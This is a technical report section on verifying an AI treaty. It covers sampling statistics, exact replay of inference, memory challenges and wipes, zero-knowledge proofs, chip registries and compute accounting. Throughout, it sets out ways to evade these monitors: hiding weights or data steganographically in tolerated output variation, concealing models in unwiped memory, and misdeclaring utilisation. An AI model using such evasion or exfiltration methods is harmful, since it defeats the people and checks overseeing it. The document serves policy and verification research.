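The sampling formula from the first section also works in reverse. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance that n random checks all miss a bad share p, to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

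p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the bad share were any larger, n clean checks would happen less than 5% of the time. The Verifier can therefore be 95% confident that the bad share is below 3/n.

The table applies this rule to an invented data centre that answers a billion requests a day.

| Clean random checks in a day | Bad share is below | Bad requests that could remain |
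| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |

The number of bad requests that could go undetected grows with the traffic, and a tiny share of the traffic may do all the harm. If one answer in a billion helps somebody make a pathogen, 10,000 checks have a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it. As with missile inspections, sampling works better against a violation that continues. If the state made 1,000 forbidden requests among a billion every day, 10,000 daily checks would have about a 97% chance of catching at least one within a year, but the state could have made up to 365,000 of them by then.

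The rule also assumes that a check always detects a bad record. If checks detect only half of the bad records, 300 clean checks put the upper limit on the share of bad records at 2% instead of 1%.

A more basic problem is that a share of traffic doesn't measure a share of computing. A secret training run could occupy every chip in a pod for a week and send out almost nothing. Baker and colleagues also warn that a Prover could encode the run's weights or data in harmless-looking inputs or outputs. Re-running model C tests whether the answers follow from the questions, but it doesn't limit what the questions contain, so a Prover could upload pieces of model F disguised as long documents attached to ordinary requests.

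### Why the same question can get different answers

Re-running a request is most useful if the declared model gives exactly the same answer each time, but language models often don't. Some of the variation is deliberate, because a program uses random numbers to pick each token according to the probabilities the model calculates. The Prover can remove this variation by recording the seed that generated those numbers.

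The rest comes from rounding. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, each 0.4 disappears in the rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. An AI chip adds up long lists of numbers, in an order that can depend on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). A tiny difference in the result can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then be quite different.

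*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured these effects in models that turn a text into a list of numbers. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results. Changing the batch size shifted the numbers by about 0.0000001 at 32-bit precision and 0.0001 at 16-bit precision. With one method of rounding to 8 bits, the numbers shifted by up to 0.03, depending on which other texts were in the batch.

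The variation depends on the conditions, so a checker who knows them can reproduce it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reproduces the variation with software that imitates the arithmetic of several Nvidia chips, so the sealed room doesn't need the same hardware as the data centre. The Prover has to record the type of chip, the exact stored weights, how it split the model across chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes during normal operation, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

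This works without the operator using slower settings, but the operator has to avoid operations in which the order of addition depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Most of the slowdown is on the checker's side, because Cankaya's software is a proof of concept that he hasn't optimised for speed. He demonstrated it on a model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the models a treaty would probably cover.

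Exact replay also makes some kinds of cheating harder. If the Prover secretly adds its own requests to a batch, the rounding errors may not match the batch size it declared.

### The cost of accepting near matches

A Verifier could instead accept answers that are close enough, but that tolerance leaves room to hide data. Where two tokens are both acceptable, the Prover's choice between them can carry part of a secret message. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) studies a thief who smuggles a model's weights out of a server this way, and tests a detection method on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Under a treaty, the Prover itself might use the same technique to get the results of secret work past the taps.

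According to Cankaya and colleagues, an attacker can still hide about 0.1 bits of data per token when the checker knows the random seed. At that rate, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1 TB model in less than three days. They assume the worst case, in which every chip runs at full capacity and the attacker controls all the outputs.

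Tolerant checks are better at detecting a substituted model. *DiFR* (2025) treats the problem as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the operator used the declared weights, precision and sampling settings, and that any differences are harmless numerical noise. The alternative is that something else was used, such as a different model or lower precision. The checker already has the output, so it can run all the tokens through the model in one pass instead of generating them one at a time. According to Cankaya, the method can detect lower precision, or any other change with at least as large a numerical effect, which leaves open whether it can detect smaller changes.

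*TOPLOC* compresses the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates on the way to an answer, into a hash. Unlike an ordinary hash, this one stays similar when the numbers change slightly. In the paper's tests, the method detected every changed model, prompt and precision setting without a false alarm, including across different types of chip. By the 3/n rule, even a method that made no errors in 1,000 tests could have an error rate of up to 0.3%, or 30 false alarms in 10,000 honest records.

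A treaty violator might also make a much subtler change than the ones in these tests, such as fine-tuning model C to behave differently only on questions about pathogens. On ordinary questions, the altered model may choose the same tokens as C, and a check of the text would pass. Cankaya suggests recording compressed activations as well, since these can differ even when the text doesn't. The Prover could try to get around this by running both models and recording C's activations, but that would roughly double the computing it needs.

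### Asking what is in memory

Even if every answer came from model C, another model could have been running on the same chips. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* examines whether a chip's owner can prove that the chip does little besides one permitted computation. Memory challenges address this by checking how much memory is left for anything else.

In a simple challenge, the Verifier names a random piece of the data a server should be holding and times the reply. A server can read its own main memory in about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds and reading it from a fast disk takes at least 3. The timing device must be close to the server, or network delays will hide the difference. Cankaya knows of no experiment that has distinguished one server's memory from another's this way over a network.

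*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a similar test for the fast memory attached to an AI chip. The operator stores an agreed block of data there, and a challenger sends challenges at random times. The chip has to use the block heavily to calculate each reply, so moving the block elsewhere should make the reply late. The challenger checks both the answer and how long it took.

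The Prover could keep model C in memory only as a decoy, so the Verifier also has to account for the rest of the memory. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a server has 1,500 GB of memory and model C takes up 1,000 GB. The Verifier could require the Prover to fill another 300 GB with random numbers, then test random locations in both the model and the random numbers. That would leave no room to train a model of C's size in the usual way, which takes several times as much memory as running it. But the last 200 GB would hold users' conversations in progress, which change constantly, and the Prover could hide a small undeclared model there.

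A memory wipe removes this hiding place by stopping all work and filling almost all of the machine's memory. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes the engineering firm's tests of the idea. The Verifier sends a short key, which the machine uses to calculate filler data in which each entry is a hash of earlier entries. The Verifier can calculate the same entries, so it doesn't need to store them all. It then asks for randomly chosen entries and allows a millisecond for each reply.

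In that time, the test machine's main processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes. Amodo Design arranged the filler so that recreating a missing entry would take at least 65,536 hashes. A machine that replies correctly must therefore have stored the entry, assuming it can't fetch the entry from elsewhere in time. All the memory and disks have to be full at once, or the Prover could move a hidden model from one to another. After the wipe, the Prover reloads only declared models.

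Amodo Design tried the basic method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory, plus an attached disk. It then measured speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and used them to estimate that wiping one tray of the newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without disks and about 24 hours with them. It expects that less than 1 GiB would not be overwritten if the machine ran a minimal operating system.

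A gap that size could hold a small model, and the Verifier would have to ask many questions to find the gap. In a rack of 100 chips with 192 GB each, a 1 GB model takes up 0.005% of the memory. By the 3/n rule, the Verifier would need about 58,000 correct replies to be 95% confident that the unfilled space was smaller than 1 GB.

### How much this would slow training

In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer considers limiting each rack of about 100 chips to 100 KB per second of communication, because large training runs usually need far more communication than inference. He estimates that a rack answering text requests needs about 20 KB per second of incoming data.

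Clymer doubts that this limit would slow training much, even if verifiers also re-ran a sample of outputs as accurately as today's prototypes can. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes to attempting tasks, which is inference. A state could use its declared chips to make the attempts with an undeclared model, and hide the best 1% of them in the small mismatches that the re-runs tolerate. Secret data centres with perhaps 5% of the state's computing could then use those attempts to update the model. Sending an updated 3 GB model back to a rack would take about eight hours at 100 KB per second, which he thinks is fast enough.

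He thinks that any one of these measures would probably make training impractical with current algorithms, and that working around it would take at least a year:

- The Verifier confirms that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computing, by measuring how much computing or memory that work needs.
- Memory wipes happen every few minutes, so a new model never finishes arriving.
- Re-runs are accurate enough to leave less than 0.01% of the output for hidden data. The state could then get only one attempt in 10,000 past the taps.

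The published wipe times are far too long for the second measure on this list. With a 43-minute wipe, wiping once a day would take up 3% of the working time, not counting the time to answer challenges and reload the models. Between daily wipes, 8.6 GB could arrive at 100 KB per second, enough for two copies of the 3 GB model.

Tolerant re-runs also miss Clymer's target. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so 0.1 hidden bits per token is roughly 0.6% of the output, or 60 times his limit. Exact replay looks more promising than faster wipes for closing that gap, if it works on large models.

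Clymer knew of no prototype that met any of his thresholds. He later said that accounting for memory and re-running outputs were both probably workable and that he expected some prototypes within months. His estimate of a year assumes that AI systems don't greatly speed up the search for training methods that need less communication.

*Notes on software based compute usage verification* points out that large amounts of ordinary, permitted inference might also produce very good training data. A state could have model C write millions of worked solutions, pass every check on them, and then use them to train model F in an undeclared building.

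## Zero-knowledge proofs that a running model is in the declared set

To repeat a request in a sealed room, the Prover has to bring the weights there and trust the equipment inside. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for the room, because the Prover would do the calculation on its own machines and send the Verifier a file that shows the result is correct and reveals nothing else.

### What the Prover proves

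Let R be the public root of the declared set. For a request x and an answer y, the Prover claims to know weights W, a random value r and a path π through the tree of models such that

1. com = Commit(W; r),
2. π leads from com to R, and
3. y = F(W, x, s).

Here F is an agreed procedure for running a model, and s is the seed for the random choice of tokens. The Verifier sees R, x, y and s, but not W, r, com or π. It therefore learns that some declared model gives this answer, but not which one.

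The proof system must be sound, meaning a Prover with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of passing with a false claim. It is zero-knowledge if someone who didn't know the secrets could have produced a file that looks just like the proof, since the proof can't then contain any information about the secrets.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives a full statement of this kind, though for one public commitment instead of a set. The statement includes a rule for when an answer ends, because otherwise a server could cut an answer short and still produce a valid proof. The seed depends partly on a random number that the client supplies, so the server can't choose the seed on its own.

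Under a treaty, x and y would also have to stay secret, because they are users' private conversations. The Prover could prove, without revealing them, that they match a hash that a network tap recorded. This would tie the proof to traffic that the Verifier knows passed through the cable.

Hiding which model ran is harder than it looks from the formula, because larger models usually need longer proofs, and a proof's length can help identify the model. The Prover could pad every proof to the length of the longest, but this would add overhead. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves hiding the model across different architectures to later work.

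### Why inference costs more than membership

A proof system turns a calculation into a list of equations, called constraints, and more constraints take longer to prove. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a path of 20 SHA-256 hashes, which is long enough for a list of a million models, takes about 150,000 constraints. They assume that each graphics processor (GPU) handles a million constraints per second, so the check would take 0.15 seconds on one GPU.

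Proving that the weights match their commitment takes longer. A 2 TB model contains about 31 billion blocks of 64 bytes, the unit that common hash functions process. Solberg built a proof circuit for one such function, BLAKE3, that takes 2.8 microseconds per block. At that rate, one GPU would need about a day for the whole model, which is far too slow to repeat for every answer but acceptable once per model. Solberg's system commits to the weights in a form that suits the proof and reuses this commitment for every answer. A treaty could require a single proof that this commitment and the one in the declared set were made to the same weights.

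The Prover must prove the third part, correct inference, again for each answer. Running a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens takes about 27 trillion multiplications. A proof can avoid repeating most of them. The Verifier can check that C is the product of two n-by-n tables A and B by picking a random column of numbers v and comparing A(Bv) with Cv. This takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³, and a wrong C almost always fails. Sumcheck, the procedure from the fine-tuning proofs, gives a similar saving.

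But the Prover still has to account for everything between the multiplications. For one text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters, Solberg counts about 600 billion committed values and 700 billion table lookups. Xia and colleagues add that many proofs use numbers about 256 bits wide, while manufacturers design AI chips for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The intermediate values can also be too large to fit in the chip's memory together, in which case the machine spends time moving them in and out.

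### Proof costs so far

In 2024, the ZKML system took about an hour to prove one inference by a model with 81 million parameters. Another system, zkLLM, proved one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in less than 15 minutes. In 2025, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) reduced the time for GPT-2, a small model, to about 22 seconds.

Two systems from 2026 handle much larger models. Anthropic's FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg's system, Sable, works on models with about 30 billion parameters.

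| System | Model | Calculation proved | Time and hardware | Hides the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds, one A100 | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | One short inference | 21.8 seconds, CPU server | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion parameters | One token after a prompt of 1,024 | 58.8 seconds, one H100 | Yes |
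| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds, one RTX PRO 6000 | No |

The zkLLM and zkGPT timings come from the survey by Xia and colleagues, who warn that such figures are not directly comparable. The FlashProve timing comes from *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method, which also reports that checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim to prove 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, but the only source is the company's blog.

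A prover that takes 15 minutes per proof makes 96 proofs a day. If the Verifier picks the requests at random and all 96 proofs pass, the 3/n rule puts the share of bad requests below about 3%. Making 10,000 proofs a day would take 104 such provers. Sable would need 11 GPUs and, at Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per proof, would cost about $640 a day, an amount a government could easily afford.

Proving every answer would require 40 to 50 more chips for each chip that serves users, because a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself. If a state set aside 1% of its chips for proofs, it could cover about 0.02% of its requests, assuming the ratio holds for its models. In a data centre with a billion requests a day, that is roughly 220,000 proofs. Even if they all passed, there could still be about 14,000 bad requests a day.

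Sable's proofs leak the weights, which is a worse problem for a treaty. Each proof reveals a few random pieces of an encoded copy of the model, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs are enough to recover every weight. At 10,000 proofs a day, a rival would have the model in two days. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve hides the weights, but according to Solberg it proves less. By default it checks only one token, the one the model ranks highest. It doesn't check random choices between tokens, and an answer that the server has cut short passes as a complete, shorter one. Each commitment can also be used for at most 688,127 batches of proofs. Neither system can yet prove a whole answer exactly while keeping the weights secret.

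### The arithmetic gap

Proofs use exact whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips use floating-point numbers and round as they go. An honest result can fail the quick check on C = AB because the two sides it compares, A(Bv) and Cv, round differently.

Most systems therefore prove a version of the model converted to whole numbers. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Solberg found that the converted version chose the same next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions in Wikipedia text. If that rate held for generated answers and each position were independent, only about 5% of 20-token answers would match completely, and a state that ran the original could not prove most of its honest answers.

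One solution is to declare the whole-number version and run it for users as well, as in Solberg's design. The loss of quality looks tolerable, since two other converted models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But companies would probably object to a treaty that dictated how they do their arithmetic.

The conversion also means that no proof exists for some inputs, because an intermediate value goes out of range. Anyone can confirm this by repeating the calculation if the weights are public, but if they are secret, the Verifier can't tell an honest failure from a refusal.

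Another solution is to prove the floating-point calculation itself. Song claims to do this for ordinary 8-bit and 16-bit serving without changing how the model runs. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its argument that the proofs reveal nothing is incomplete.

### Checking one random path through the model

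*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, from March 2026, gives up certainty in exchange for speed. It works with ordinary floating-point values and allows for small rounding differences. A model consists of layers of units called neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the layer before:

aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ),

where the aᵢ are the activations that feed into neuron j, the wᵢⱼ are weights and φ is a fixed function. The protocol goes as follows.

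1. The Prover answers the request and commits to all the activations with a Merkle tree.
2. The Verifier picks a random path from the output back to the input, with one neuron in each layer.
3. The Prover opens the activations and weights that feed into each neuron on the path.
4. The Verifier recomputes those neurons and compares the results.

The researchers rejected a simpler test that checks scattered neurons because two models often differ mainly in their later layers, so a check on an early neuron would probably pass. A complete path also ends at the input, which the Prover can't change.

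On a model with 7 billion parameters, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce its proof on the same computer. The Verifier's check took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM, but the proof was larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB.

The evidence for security is experimental. The method distinguished the base version of Llama 2 from its fine-tuned chat version. The researchers also tried to forge activations that would fit the committed weights and still give a false answer. None of the forgeries came close to passing on any of about 3.5 million paths, but the researchers note that a better attack may exist. Their formal guarantee covers only a Prover running a substitute model whose answers differ substantially from the declared model's. It wouldn't cover a version of model C that differs only in one forbidden skill.

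A Prover that is free to forge the activations could alter just one neuron in a layer of N, which a random path would find with probability 1/N. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, a 95% chance of detection would take about 12,300 paths. At 3.4 MB each, these would total about 42 GB, three times the size of the 7-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per weight. Many of the openings would overlap, which would reduce the total, but the savings can still disappear quickly.

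The protocol isn't zero-knowledge, because the Prover reveals real weights and activations. The paper suggests that the Prover could instead give a zero-knowledge proof that the path is correct. This would take much less computation than proving the whole calculation, because one path contains only a tiny part of the model.

That combination could suit a treaty. The Prover would commit to the activations behind every answer at once, and the Verifier would choose later which answers to check. Storage would be a problem, since the activations in the researchers' test take up about 100 MB at 2 bytes each. For a billion requests a day, that would be 100 million GB. The Prover would have to recompute the activations on demand instead, and they would match the commitment only if the replay were exact.

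### Proving a sample of the training

The developer of a declared model also needs to give an honest account of its training. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue in their June 2026 design that this figure applies only to proofs of the complete calculation. They estimate that their design would add about 2 to 10% overhead for the developer, and think a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months. Special verification chips would take six to ten years.

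The developer first commits to the architecture, data and initial weights, and an auditor's network tap provides independent evidence. The proof adds a way to avoid repeating the training.

1. During each training step, the chips hash six tables of intermediate values in every layer.
2. After the developer has fixed these hashes, the auditor picks a step and some random entries in its tables.
3. The developer repeats the step on ordinary chips and feeds the values to the proof program.
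4. The program confirms that the values match the hashes. It then recalculates only the chosen entries.

To reproduce the chip's floating-point arithmetic, the program splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, all whole numbers, and applies the chip's rounding rules to them. Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints. This arithmetic accounts for more than 99% of the work of producing a proof, and checking paths through the hash trees accounts for less than 0.1%.

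The auditor checks 4,605 entries in a typical table. If 1% of the entries are false, the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 10^20. If only one entry in 10,000 is false, the chance of catching any is about 37%. The paper does not establish how small a change could still help someone cheat.

Proving one full training step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take an estimated seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. A training run that costs $100 million and has 100,000 steps spends about $1,000 per step, so proving every step would cost 14 times as much as the training, even with sampling within each step. The overhead falls to a few percent only because the auditor also samples which steps to check. The suggested mix is 10 proofs of full steps and about 10,600 smaller proofs, for a total of $326,000. Any given step would probably go unchecked, so a change confined to a few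 steps could easily escape detection.

Large violations are easier to catch. If a developer secretly trained on twice the declared amount of data, checking seven random batches would give a 99% chance of finding undeclared data. If it ran extra steps, the tap would record too many exchanges between the machines. To check only that a run stayed below a computing limit, the authors think $15,000 to $25,000 of proofs would be enough.

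Few of these figures are measurements. The main exception is the 1.6 to 8.2% overhead of making chips give identical results each time, which rose with text length in the paper's tests. Those tests left out tensor parallelism, a common way to split each layer across several chips. With it, the settings that give repeatable results cut the speed of some exchanges between chips by 64 to 89%. The new software that the paper proposes to avoid this loss hasn't been built.

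They list 13 open problems and consider three critical. Developers need a faster way to make one part of the training calculation repeatable. Auditors need a reliable way to match the bytes on a cable to the tables in the model. Most seriously, nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how to adjust each weight, for a complete language model in floating-point arithmetic. The first goal is a proof for a model with one million parameters. If that turns out to be impossible, they say they would have to redesign the protocol.

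Hardware faults are another open problem. The paper estimates that a run of this size would have between 100 and 1,000 errors in which a chip gives a wrong result without reporting a fault. A single error looks the same as tampering, so an honest developer could fail a check, and a dishonest one could blame the hardware.

The 36-month estimate runs to mid-2029 and depends on several research communities making progress together. It covers only the first, longest phase of training, and only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The design would need extensions for reinforcement learning and for the many leading models that use only some of their weights for each token.

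### Answers that nobody submits for proof

An inference proof covers one request and one answer. The Prover can generate the proof on any machine, at any later time, so it doesn't establish which chips produced the answer or what else those chips were doing.

If the Prover chose which answers to prove, it could leave out any that came from an undeclared model. The Verifier therefore has to pick the answers at random from the traffic its taps have recorded, and treat a missing proof as a failure. Even then, a state could answer every user with model C, prove all of those answers, and run model F for its weapons laboratory where no tap records the traffic.

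## What the schemes can show about undeclared models

A list of declared models, however accurate, contains no evidence about a model F that the Prover left off it. To conclude that there is no F, the Verifier needs an argument about everything that could have produced or run one. The proposals rely on some version of this argument:

1. A model that the treaty covers takes many advanced chips to train, or to serve to many users.
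2. The Verifier knows about all of those chips.
3. The Prover's declarations account for everything the known chips did.
4. Every declared use ran a declared model.
5. The Prover has no covered model from another source, such as a model that it trained before the treaty, stole, downloaded or copied by imitation.

Together these premises imply that the Prover has no undeclared model of the covered kind. If only the last premise fails, an old or stolen model can be stored on a disk, but nobody can serve it widely without using chips the Verifier is watching. Hidden chips are a bigger problem, because the Prover can train and run F on them.

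If each of the five premises had an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 77%.

### How many chips a covered model needs

Today's leading training runs fit the first premise well. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computing power used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. The largest machines contain more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, ordinary computer chips are a poor substitute because delays and memory limits make each small chip much less useful than its raw speed suggests.

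But a treaty has to name a limit, and a fixed limit becomes easier to reach every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. Better training methods also reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If that amount halved every year, to use an invented rate, a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 3 × 10^24 after five years, which a thousand Nvidia H100 chips could do in about three months.

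A limit on chips may even encourage this. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan says export controls left Chinese developers short of chips, so they turned to better algorithms and engineering.

Two readers discussing AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for a deal between the United States and China, disagree about how much more efficient AI can become. One argues that researchers will probably find an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. The other replies that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing, so small laboratories are unlikely to find such an algorithm first. If the second reader is right, a limit on chips also slows the research that would undermine that limit. Neither offers measurements, and a verification scheme can't settle the disagreement, because a new algorithm can exist as a few pages of text.

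MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would therefore ban large training runs and some research, including research that could make the agreement harder to verify. The research ban protects the premise about chips, but compliance with it is much harder to check.

Scher and Thiergart expect a state that breaks a ban on large runs to spread the work over many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. The sites would train copies of the model separately and combine the results from time to time. A model with a trillion weights at 2 bytes each takes 160 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits per second, so exchanging it once an hour would take up about 4% of the time. Exchanging updates so rarely might make the model learn more slowly, and the size of this effect is hard to predict for the largest models. Still, a Verifier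 that looks only for city-sized data centres could miss such a run.

Serving a model on a small scale takes even less. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, a hundred chips produce 17 billion a day, enough for 1,700 automated researchers each using 10 million tokens a day. That might be all a weapons laboratory wants. The premise is therefore plausible only for mass use, such as a public chatbot or the automation of a large part of an economy.

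### Finding all the chips

Governments could monitor new chips quite closely because so few companies can make them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A chip registry modelled on New START's database could therefore begin tracking chips when they leave the factory.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. They describe two ways to confirm that a chip is at its registered location. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Alternatively, the chip can answer timed messages from servers around the world. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if a message and its reply make the round trip within 2 milliseconds,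 the chip is at most about 200 km from the server. The owner can delay replies, but this only makes the chip seem farther away. However, if someone extracts the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies, another machine can answer in its place.

Neither method finds a chip that never entered the registry, and millions of chips are already in use. Public records are too incomplete to fill this gap. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* used them to list over 500 machines and estimated that the list captured 10–20% of the total. A treaty would need sellers' customer records and inspections.

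A registry can lose track of chips through smuggling. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

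The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from court cases and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were diverted, and scales this up by assuming that about a quarter of the diverted chips came to light. It gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles, and gives about 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about how much diversion has gone unnoticed. Epoch AI says the evidence can't distinguish a detection rate of 10% from one of 80%.

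One of the cases resembles the problem a registry would face. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia counted the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Comparing the two numbers revealed a gap of about 50,000 chips but not their location, and nobody has proved that they went to China.

Small shipments are harder to notice. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation that investigates illicit trade, used trade and corporate records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total. They reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. A state that organised the smuggling itself could falsify such records or keep them secret.

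These figures come from smuggling that one government tried to stop and the receiving country allowed. Under a treaty, China would have to declare the smuggled chips, and many are probably in ordinary companies, where staff could report them. The estimates therefore measure how many chips can escape export controls, and the number a state could hide from treaty inspectors may be much smaller.

### AI 2040's tracking target

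*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the most specific target for finding chips. It presents its scenario, Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through customer records, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can inspect. The group estimates that this would track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario.

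The group's supplement on covert projects is more cautious. As quoted by a reader in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post by a member of the group, it estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and that both sides did their jobs competently. The 98.5% figure looks like the remainder after subtracting the top of that range, so if values above and below the interval are equally likely, the group would put the chance of a larger hidden share at about 10%. The post also says that team members had different intuitions and that substantial uncertainty remains.

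*Introducing Plan A* concludes that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be open to American audits, but the supplement's range is a share of the world's computing, not China's. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 9% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If its share were the same when the deal began, a hidden 1.4% of the world's computing would be about 15% of China's.

Other evidence for the target is limited. In an interview summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimates that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that states could declare. This suggests that most chips are easy to find if their owners don't move them, but a state that expected a deal would have a year or more to move some.

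### Compute accounting

Even if the Verifier has found every chip, it still has to establish what they all did. Compute accounting compares the work that a state declares with the work its chips could have done. For a state with a million H100s, a year's accounts could go as follows.

1. **Work out the capacity.** A million chips have 8.76 billion chip-hours in a year.
2. **Take the declared jobs.** For each one, the Prover states the model, the chips and the amount of work. A standard estimate for training is 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens), in FLOP. For inference it is 2 × (number of weights) for each token.
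3. **Check a random sample of the jobs**, for example by running parts of them again.
4. **Convert the work into chip-hours.** This depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that a program achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% is a reasonable figure for a large training run.
5. **Subtract idle time.** Power meters help here, because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one.
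6. **Compare what is left with the smallest forbidden run.** If too few chip-hours remain, the state can't have carried one out on these chips.

The fourth step is the easiest to exploit. Suppose the Prover declares that its programs ran at 38% of top speed, when they could have run at 40%. The declared work then needed only 95% of the chip-hours claimed for it, and the other 5% could have gone to a secret job. The power meters would still show busy chips. The Verifier therefore has to know how fast the declared work could have run, not just how fast the Prover says it ran. Baker and colleagues list estimating this speed, and the power use that should go with it, among the field's open problems. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone can identify a chip's work when a state is trying to disguise it, though they think temporary access to the code would help.

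How accurate do the accounts have to be? Let H be the size of the smallest forbidden run, C the number of chips, a the top speed of one chip, u the utilisation and T the length of time. The unexplained share e has to satisfy

e < H / (C·a·u·T).

Suppose a million chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, run at 40% utilisation for a year. To rule out an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP, the unaccounted share of their computing would have to be below 0.8%. For a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit is 4%. Under Clymer's suggested target of accounting for more than 95% of the computing, the remainder could still hide up to six runs of 10^26 FLOP a year.

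The period also has to be long enough, because a developer can save a model and continue training it the next month. An unexplained 9% of one month's computing is too little for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so every monthly report could appear compliant, but 9% of a year's computing is enough for 11 such runs. Honest errors would partly cancel out over the year, whereas a cheat's errors would all be in the same direction. The Verifier therefore has to add up the unexplained computing over the life of the treaty, and the permitted margin shrinks as the total grows.

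### If 2% of a million chips escape

Suppose that 2% of the million chips, or 20,000, are unaccounted for because they are hidden or because nobody can explain what they did. The time they need for a run of 10^26 FLOP depends on arithmetic precision and utilisation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's top speed with 8-bit numbers as 1,979 trillion operations per second, about twice the 16-bit speed used above. The table also includes the shares from *AI 2040*, applied to the same million chips.

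| Speed of each chip | 2% (20,000 chips) | 1.5% (15,000 chips) | 0.1% (1,000 chips) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit, at 40% of top speed | 145 days | 193 days | 7.9 years |
| 8-bit, at 40% of top speed | 73 days | 97 days | 4 years |
| 8-bit, at full top speed | 29 days | 39 days | 1.6 years |

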